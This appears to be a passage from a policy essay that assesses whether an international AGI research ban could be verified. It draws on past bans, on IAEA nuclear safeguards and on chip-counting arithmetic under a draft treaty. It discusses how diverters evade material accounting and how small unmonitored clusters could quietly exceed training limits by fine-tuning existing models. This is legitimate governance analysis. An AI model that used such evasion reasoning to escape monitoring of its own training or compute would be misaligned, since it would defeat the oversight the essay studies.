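Ambition at home probably mattered more. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetics, a field in which the country lagged badly. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), he is supposed to have said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Scientists who joined the programme had to attend KGB briefings about the supposed American effort, although the heads of the intelligence services probably knew that it had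 ended. The suspicion seems to have been most useful for reassuring staff and winning over doubtful generals. It was also hard to disprove. When a Soviet delegation toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

The convention still has no means of verification, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its members in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A working group is due to make recommendations on this to a conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had only five days of negotiation left (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

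The Biological Weapons Convention has probably done some good, since most members seem to comply and hardly any government will defend these weapons in public. But the Soviet Union, and then Russia, violated it for its first seventeen years with a program that employed tens of thousands of people. An AGI project might need far fewer people, which could make it easier to hide.

### When encryption was a munition

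Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, American law treated most encryption software as a munition, and the Commerce Department kept similar controls for several years after that. Americans could study and use encryption within the country, but they needed a licence to export it. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, so the rules also restricted what researchers could publish.

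Officials had a clear numerical limit for encryption exports. In the early 1990s, companies could fairly easily get permission to export programs with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one in about eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. The government later raised the limit to 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many keys, but in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Faster computers had made the permitted encryption too weak to be worth buying. A fixed cap on AI training would also stop working over time, because better algorithms would make the permitted models too strong.

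Individuals got round the controls easily. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP that let ordinary people encrypt their email. He feared Congress would require a way for the government to read everyone's messages, and he wanted the program to spread first. It soon reached users around the world. The Customs Service investigated him for three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. Zimmermann always said he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

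In 1995 MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a $55 book. Anyone abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into working software. According to *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, the publisher asked the State Department whether the book needed a licence and never got an answer. Officials had already let another book of encryption code leave the country but had ruled that a floppy disk with essentially the same code was a defence article.

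In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sent the State Department an encryption method he had invented and asked for permission to share it. Officials replied that he would need a licence to export the program, his paper about it, or his instructions in plain English. He sued, and in 1999 a divided appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects source code, even though a computer can run it, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She objected especially that officials had wide discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

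The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. But in April 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, according to EPIC's *Previous Crypto Policy News*. That court added that national security can sometimes outweigh the protection. An American law that made researchers get permission before publishing AI methods would face the same First Amendment challenge. Judges might accept it if it had narrow terms, short deadlines and quick court review. A limit on training runs would be easier to defend, since running thousands of chips for months is much less like speech.

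The lawsuits added to the pressure, but commerce probably did more to end the controls. By 1999 researchers had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than eighteen months earlier. American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shopping needed strong encryption. By the end of the decade policymakers had accepted that strong encryption was good for the economy, internet security and civil liberties, according to New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history*. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review.

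The controls did work on companies with products to sell. Netscape offered a weak version of its browser abroad and a strong one at home. Fletcher cites evidence that companies even avoided criticising the rules in case it hurt their next application. A ban on AGI research could similarly constrain large AI companies, which have offices, customers and a lot to lose. It would constrain an individual like Zimmermann much less, if an algorithm and a home computer were enough to do the research.

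### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government reads the rule as covering even private citizens who work out a design without seeing a classified document.

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication, warning that wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by a computer programmer containing much of the same information. The government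 dropped its case the next day, and the article came out in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Morland's readers still could not build a bomb, because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium. A leaked AI training method would be more useful to anyone who already had enough chips. The born-secret rule also covers a fairly narrow subject, and few people would arrive at a hydrogen bomb design unintentionally. A similar rule for AI could affect the thousands of programmers who try to make neural networks train faster.

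### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities. Biologists do it routinely, and most of it is harmless. The dispute is over experiments that might make a dangerous germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do these experiments to learn which natural strains to watch.

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for research that could "reasonably" be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause exempted tests on natural strains unless those tests were likely to have the same effect. It applied only to federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could continue, although the government asked them to stop voluntarily.

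Officials had trouble almost at once deciding which research the pause should cover. It initially halted 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, let 10 of them resume. Some scientists had complained that the pause was blocking work on vaccines and on animals for testing MERS treatments.

In one disputed project, EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH asked whether the plan fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, because the viruses had never been shown to infect people. NIH agreed, on the condition that the researchers stop and report it if an altered virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original. In one later experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice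 infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth denied. (The viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have been its source.) Senators and NIH officials then argued in public about whether the work had been gain-of-function research, which it probably was in the everyday sense of the phrase but not under the official definition.

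The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of experiments expected to enhance "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them very ill. Over the next few years, funding agencies referred only a handful of projects to the review panel. In 2022 Boston University scientists put the spike protein of the mild Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the new virus killed 80% of the mice they infected. NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself, and that the new virus was less dangerous than the early strain, which killed all the mice. Whether the scientists had enhanced a virus depended on which of the two parent viruses was used for comparison.

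A broader policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace it and to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ resistant to treatment or changing which animals it can infect. It covers work that could "seek or achieve" any of them with serious consequences for society, so a surprising result could put a scientist in violation. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. By summer, NIH had moved to suspend more than 40 projects, including studies of tuberculosis, in which researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how treatments fail. The White House missed its September deadline for the replacement policy.

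After more than a decade, officials were still rewriting their definition of the restricted research, even though it covered only a small part of one science, with named germs and measurable effects. Most of the researchers depended on government funding, and those whose grants officials halted mostly stopped, so control over funding can produce compliance even when the definition is poor. But "better methods for training general-purpose AI" is much harder to define, and much AGI research happens in private companies that do not need government grants.

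### Cloned and gene-edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories not to attempt it either. In 1998 members of the Council of Europe began signing a protocol that prohibits any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". Many countries passed their own laws, but the United States never enacted a national ban. A proposed UN treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, and the UN adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead.

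As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done it in 2002 but never produced evidence. Laws, disgust and the difficulty of cloning all discouraged people from trying. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they placed embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with women would expect many miscarriages, and very few customers would pay for it.

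Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways later generations can inherit, became much easier after biologists developed the CRISPR method in 2012. In 2015 scientists at an international meeting said it would be "irresponsible" to use it to create a child until it was safe and society broadly agreed. A 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it.

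He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, started pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, which Chinese guidelines had forbidden since 2003. In November 2018 a journalist found his trial in a Chinese registry, and he announced that twin girls had been born with edits intended to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. The guidelines carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical approval, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China has since made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

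Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans, and some told him not to go ahead, but none alerted the authorities in time. The ban failed to stop a determined researcher with a small team, but it succeeded to the extent that nobody is known to have followed him. Scientists condemned the work almost unanimously, so young biologists could see that copying it would end their careers.

Cloning and editing bans also have an unusually clear line. In many countries, scientists may edit or clone embryos in a dish, but placing one in a uterus is a crime. Most of the research could therefore continue. A ban on AGI research that prohibited only the final step would allow almost everything its supporters worry about, since a laboratory might build the dangerous system before reaching any step as obvious as starting a pregnancy.

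The clearest test of these bans may still be ahead. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If embryo editing can one day protect children from disease, the ban will have to hold despite demand from parents.

### Which features predict compliance

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) looks for patterns in the history of arms control. It weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it, and considers whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many states have to join. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but most states have given up chemical weapons and several keep nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are more useful. For research outside the military, profit and the scientists'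 own opinions also matter.

| Restricted work | Military value | Profit | Can outsiders see it? | Clear line? | Did scientists agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Low | Poorly | No, it depends on purpose | Publicly, yes | Vast Soviet violation; most others seem to comply |
| Exporting encryption | High | High | Products yes, copies no | Yes, key length | Mostly opposed | Government gave up |
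| Risky virus experiments | Low | Low | Through grant applications | No | Divided | Funded laboratories mostly complied |
| Cloned or edited children | Very low | Low so far | Eventually | Yes, pregnancy | Yes, strongly | No known clones; three edited children |
| AGI research | Very high | Very high | Large training runs yes, ideas no | No | Divided | |

Value seems to be the best predictor of whether a ban holds. Encryption had the clearest line in the table, but the controls collapsed because too many people wanted the product. The bans on cloning and editing held where there was little to gain from breaking them. The cases are too few, and their features overlap too much, to show how much each feature matters. Cloning combined a clear line, little value and strong agreement among scientists, so its success does not prove that any one of them would be enough.

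Lamberth and Scharre list the Biological Weapons Convention among the absolute bans that have succeeded. This seems too generous, because the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty, and because the treaty allows work on germs for peaceful purposes. Their other examples are the bans on chemical weapons, land mines and cluster munitions. A soldier can recognise a land mine or a cluster bomb, but prohibited AGI research, like prohibited work on germs, would be harder to tell apart from legal research.

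Rules that people can break by accident are also fragile. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned their restraint. Similarly, if an AI laboratory accidentally discovered a much cheaper training method, its rivals might mistake it for the result of a secret project and break the ban in response.

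A ban on AGI research would have the advantage that few parties need to agree to it. Lamberth and Scharre think Cold War agreements were easier to reach because only two superpowers had to agree, and frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China. That advantage will shrink if training gets cheaper.

Scientists' opinions are the most likely of these features to change. Tens of thousands of people have signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, and more than 1,100 AI company employees have asked for ways to slow down, but thousands of others work on more capable models and regard it as a good career. When biologists condemned He Jiankui, they were defending a rule that nearly all of them already followed, and AI researchers have no such rule. A serious accident or strong evidence that AGI would be uncontrollable might create one, which would do more for compliance than a slightly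 better definition of AGI.

### Has anyone given up a general-purpose technology?

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that people could relinquish AGI because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that anyone had given up for good. The cases here do not contradict them. Germ weapons and cloned babies are specific uses of biology, and other biological research continued. Encryption is a general-purpose technology, and even an attempt to restrict only the export of strong encryption failed within a decade of the internet's arrival.

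Two other precedents also fall short of a lasting worldwide ban. Japan's rulers greatly reduced the use of guns after about 1600 but never abolished them, and the country rearmed in the nineteenth century when foreign warships arrived. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while other countries built new ones.

The best counterexample may be the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids until the 1987 Montreal Protocol led to the end of nearly all production worldwide. When some factories in eastern China apparently started production again after 2012, monitoring stations detected the gas in the air, and emissions fell once the violation became public. But CFCs were a family of products, and industry had substitutes for most of their uses. There is no substitute for a machine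 that can do any job, and secret AI research does not release a gas that monitoring stations could detect.

So the claim holds, but it may not be the right test of a ban. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI and would lift the halt once someone could build superintelligence safely. They are asking the world to avoid one branch of a technology for a few decades, as it has with human cloning since 1997. This would be harder with AGI because the largest companies want to build it more than any other kind of AI, whereas human cloning had hardly any customers.

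## Why nuclear material is easier to verify than software

No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all but five members promise not to acquire them. (North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.) Earlier bans suggest that governments would rarely keep such a promise, because few things are worth more to them than a nuclear weapon. Inspections are part of the reason this treaty has done better, and critics of an AGI ban argue that inspectors could do nothing similar with software.

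### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspections, which it calls safeguards. Each government first declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites. It gives the IAEA floor plans, which inspectors compare with the real building during and after construction. Operators record all the material that enters or leaves each part of a plant and regularly measure what is there. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

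Nuclear inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount that someone might be able to turn into a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Inspectors also have to notice the loss before the material could be made into a bomb. The agency estimates that an experienced, fully equipped bomb-maker would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb parts from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check some materials monthly and others only once a year. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to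 a half of the official quantity.

To detect a loss, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock. Here is a year's balance for an imaginary plant that makes plutonium fuel:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Measured stock on 1 January | 100 |
| Received during the year | +300 |
| Shipped during the year | −290 |
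| Stock the plant should have | 110 |
| Measured stock on 31 December | 102 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 |

Plants that divert no material have gaps too, because powder sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. The IAEA expects a plutonium fuel plant to balance its material accounts with a standard deviation of about 0.5%, which is 1.5 kg if we apply it to the 300 kg received. A gap of 8 kg is more than five standard deviations, so measurement error is very unlikely to explain it.

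Thieves could try to avoid detection by taking less at a time. Suppose inspectors investigate any gap above three standard deviations, or 4.5 kg, which an honest plant would exceed about once in 700 years. If managers steal 3 kg a year, the gap has only a 16% chance of exceeding that threshold in any one year, and after three years they have enough for a bomb. But inspectors also add up the gaps from year to year. Random errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the three-year total is about 2.6 kg, and the missing 9 kg is about three and a half times that.

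This method works much less well at large plants. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the expected error is 1%. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, the standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Monthly balances would reduce it to about 7 kg, but even then inspectors could easily mistake a theft of 8 kg for ordinary error.

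Inspectors therefore also close containers with seals that are hard to open or counterfeit without leaving signs, and point cameras at the storeroom. If a container's seal is intact and the recording shows that nobody touched it, they can rely on their last measurement of it. To catch managers who have falsified the accounts or filled containers with something else, they make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a random sample. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

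Inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths. A laboratory can pick out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure how enriched their uranium is. If a government has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 4%, and a particle from the wall turns out to be 60% enriched, the government has to explain the discrepancy.

This verification cost the IAEA about $150 million in 2022. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the treaty's standard safeguards.

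### What inspectors missed in Iraq and Syria

States that wanted a bomb generally built secret facilities. In the 1980s Iraq declared its civilian nuclear sites, let inspectors in and was "outwardly in full compliance", according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Meanwhile it was running a large weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Newspapers had speculated about secret work for years, but an IAEA account of the later inspections says "no hard information was available".

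The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Even then, Iraqi officials left the main weapons sites off their revised list. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

The inspectors had counted the declared material correctly. Their agreements applied to all the nuclear material in a country, but in practice they checked only what the government had declared and did not look for secret sites. Baker lists several reasons experts have given for this gap. Negotiators around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and they thought few countries could build a complete set of plants without help. They also believed governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked.

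After Iraq, the IAEA began taking environmental samples, which its existing agreements allowed. In 1997 it also adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more activities, including uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that now enrich most uranium) and some research. Inspectors can visit nearly any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. At places with no declared nuclear role, though, they may have to start with environmental samples. The protocol is voluntary (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2015).

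Syria had not accepted the protocol when Israel bombed a building in its eastern desert in September 2007. Nearly four years later, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Some of the evidence came from records of Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria's atomic energy agency said it had bought large amounts for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and the agency stopped deliveries after the bombing. Inspectors could find such contradictions once they knew where to look, but they had not found the reactor before it was bombed.

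The protocol has helped, though few states have tested it. Baker knows of no state that built a secret enrichment plant or reactor while the protocol was in force there. But the IAEA still cannot reliably search a whole country on its own, and it depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

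### Does AI have an observable footprint?

Koonin puts nuclear weapons at the easy end of a spectrum of detectability, biological weapons in the middle and AI at the hard end. Satellites can photograph reactors and enrichment plants, and seismometers can pick up a nuclear test. A germ-weapons programme may need only a laboratory, but it can still give itself away. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, large trials need many animals or people, and a government that suddenly vaccinates its population against a rare disease may be planning to spread it. (Koonin adds that AI is weakening the first of these checks, by helping people design sequences that the screening databases might not recognise.)

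He thinks AI development offers nothing equivalent. A national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint", and training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like forecasting the weather.

Ideas, code and finished models are clearly harder to verify than nuclear material. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model is a 140-gigabyte file. It fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and anyone with a fast home connection could send it abroad in about 20 minutes.

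How easily outsiders can detect a training run depends on its scale. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 6.4 million chip-hours to train, which 2,000 chips could supply in a little over four months while drawing perhaps 3 megawatts. A passer-by could not tell the building that housed them from any other data centre. The company renting out the chips might be able to distinguish AI training from other work, such as conventional weather modelling, which uses more precise arithmetic, but a foreign government would need that company's help.

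The largest AI data centres need around a gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. They take up huge sites with their own substations or gas turbines, and researchers outside government already follow their construction through satellite images and building permits. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that governments can learn broadly what a rival has invested in chips and power without its cooperation. But they cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing.

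Koonin could fairly reply that such a footprint is not *unique*, because a company might use the building for advertising. But nuclear inspectors have the same problem. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so a satellite image of an enrichment plant does not show what it is for, and inspectors have to go inside. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for a bomb each year could also fit in a warehouse and use perhaps 100 kilowatts, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest data centres need. If it were secret, it would be much harder to spot from above than a frontier training site.

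So Koonin's spectrum puts too much weight on size. Nuclear material is easier to verify mainly because of what happens once inspectors are inside.

### Comparing uranium, chips and files

Chips and files need separate columns because they differ from each other almost as much as either differs from uranium.

| Property | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model files, code and ideas |
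|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rare, and the hardest part of a bomb to get | Few factories make them, but millions are in use | Not scarce once someone releases them |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Takes minutes and leaves the original in place |
| Physical signature | Radiation and stray particles | Heat and power use, if there are many | Practically none |
| Measurement | Weight and enrichment, with a known error | Counting, which does not reveal what they computed | No agreed unit of danger |
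| Published knowledge | Basic physics is public, detailed bomb designs are secret | Many manufacturing methods are secret | Many of the main methods are public |
| Civilian use | Mostly power stations and research reactors | Most industries | Most industries |
| Time to hide or move | Hours or more, and traces may remain for years | Hours for a few, months for a large site | Seconds or minutes |

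The biggest obstacle to verifying software is that it can be copied. Inspectors can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is then 8 kg short, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

A chip can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors could number chips and expect the count to match exactly, as they do with sealed bundles of reactor fuel. The count would show whether any chips were missing, but not how the owner had used the rest. Inspectors can tell from uranium itself how far someone has enriched it, but a chip used for months to train a banned model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. To find out what a chip had been used for, they would need trustworthy logs or some other record of the computation.

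A significant quantity for AI would also keep shrinking. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, and the 8 kg figure has been in use for decades, even if it is too generous. If that figure fell by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume for the computation needed to reach a given AI capability, it would be about 100 grams after four years, far below the 1.5 kg error in the fuel plant's accounts.

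AI software is also harder to verify because so many civilian industries use it. A country has a limited number of nuclear facilities, and IAEA inspectors never visit most other businesses. Inspectors who tried to track AI software everywhere would have to visit hospitals, banks and game studios.

### Nuclear inspectors have trouble with research too

Nuclear safeguards mainly track material, so comparing plutonium with source code makes nuclear verification look better than it is. It is fairer to compare AI research with research on bomb design, which inspectors also find very hard to check.

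Even under the Additional Protocol, the only research that governments must report is on how to produce and process nuclear material, such as better ways to enrich uranium. The protocol's definition of this research excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and does not list weapon design. A physicist who simulates a bomb explosion on a computer uses no uranium, so a material balance cannot reveal the work. Baker says inspectors missed weapons research in Yugoslavia.

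Some of the best evidence about Iran's weapons research came from a Tehran warehouse, where Israeli agents stole 55,000 pages and 183 discs of nuclear records on the night of 31 January 2018, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank that takes a hard line on Iran. IAEA inspectors later took samples at three undeclared sites in Iran, acting at least partly on tips from other governments, and found uranium particles that Iranian officials struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a success for the Additional Protocol, but it came slowly, since much of the suspected work seems to have taken place by the early 2000s. The inspectors could confirm the work only because someone had handled uranium at the sites. Their samples would have shown nothing if the Iranians had used only computers.

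Governments can accept this gap because a bomb design is of little use without the material. An AI treaty could likewise control chips and leave research alone, but research would keep reducing the number of chips a violator needs. Something similar happened with uranium enrichment. During the Second World War the United States used a building with wings half a mile long, and better centrifuges later let countries do the work in a much smaller space. That change took decades, though, and AI methods improve much faster.

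### What arms-control scholars conclude

Lamberth and Scharre write that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, so inspectors verifying limits on military AI would have to examine its software. The owner could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left, whereas building a new missile takes much longer. A device that continuously monitored the software for changes might solve this, but it could also cause a crisis if an army made a harmless update just before a war and its enemy took the alert as proof of cheating. Another option is to build the permitted program permanently into the hardware.

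Another suggestion is to restrict something that outsiders can see. For example, if governments fear swarms of intelligent drones, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder.

AGI research has no outward behaviour to regulate, so the obvious alternative is to regulate large collections of chips. Lamberth and Scharre think chip controls could work even if some chips were diverted, because anyone evading the ban would need a great many. But the controls help mostly before training is complete, since running a finished model usually takes far less computation. Finished models also spread. Developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 within 14 months, and Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in 2023 despite the company's attempt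 to limit access.

Baker, who did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, is more hopeful, but only about training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each likely objection to inspecting AI data centres could become no worse than one that nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments worry about spies, for instance, but the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their design. An AI treaty would need an equivalent way for inspectors to check how a company had used its chips without seeing its data or code. It would also need a modest first inspection system that governments could tighten later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA's first safeguards covered only small reactors.

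This argument is reasonable, though overcoming each objection separately is easier than overcoming all of them in one treaty. Nuclear negotiators were also motivated by Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and Baker acknowledges that some of the risks from AI are more speculative. The IAEA got its stronger powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Supporters of an AGI ban cannot count on a similar chance to strengthen enforcement after a failure, because they think the first failure might be irreversible.

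Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under harsher assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They say governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They base this on controlling chips, which they consider much easier than controlling data or algorithms.

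Ideas, code, finished models and small experiments are far harder to verify than nuclear material. The difference is much smaller for the largest training runs, which need equipment that inspectors can find and count. Most of the work that Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty restricts is hard to verify. Of the four kinds of work it covers, only advances in chip manufacturing usually need a large, specialised plant. People can use much more ordinary equipment to design chips, improve training methods or work out how to train models across scattered computers. Using a new method to train a frontier model would probably still require thousands of chips, which inspectors could count.

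## How far counting chips can enforce a research ban

A government that controls the chips needed for frontier AI can limit training without reading anyone's code. It has much less control over research, because many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms need only a handful of chips.

### Why AI chips are the nearest thing to nuclear material

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. To print circuits, those plants need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, another essential part. A country with its own uranium can start a bomb programme underground, but secretly copying this supply chain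 would be very hard. China is a partial exception, since it already makes some notable AI chips.

MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Members would have to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip, used here as the unit of measurement) within 120 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The Executive Council could limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because China claims it, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

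New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because nobody has a complete list of where the existing ones are. It is also unclear which chips should count as AI chips. Harack and colleagues point out that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty would have to either cover those cards or limit what they can do. The draft treaty measures a cluster's total capacity, which largely avoids the question of what counts as an AI chip.

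### What 16 chips can do

The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. It also forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents; a set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with low-precision 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. With more precise 16-bit numbers, both would take twice as long.

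The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could secretly exceed the approval threshold in about a week, but would need far longer to complete a forbidden run.

The draft has another limit that 16 chips would reach much sooner. Developers may use at most 10²³ operations to further train a model that existed when the treaty took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty could not stop people from using those models, so the limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in 73 days. A small group that wanted to break the rules would therefore do better to improve an existing model than to train a new one.

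The same arithmetic gives the times for other clusters. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling and other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | When Scher and colleagues expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
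| 1,000 | 700 kW | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

### Which clusters inspectors could find

A site with 100,000 chips gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images, and companies tend to announce such sites anyway. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 chips. They suggest sending inspectors to other facilities that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, because a government might try to hide a data centre inside one.

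Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to find a cluster of 1,000 chips. Satellites help only a little at that size, and power records hardly at all. Investigators would depend more on sales records, physical inspections and interviews with people who build and repair data centres. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A hundred chips use about as much power as one fast electric-car charger at a motorway service station, and 16 use about as much as a charger in someone's garage. For clusters of 16 chips, Scher and colleagues still rate four methods as very useful to foreign inspectors: mandatory reporting by the owners, supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

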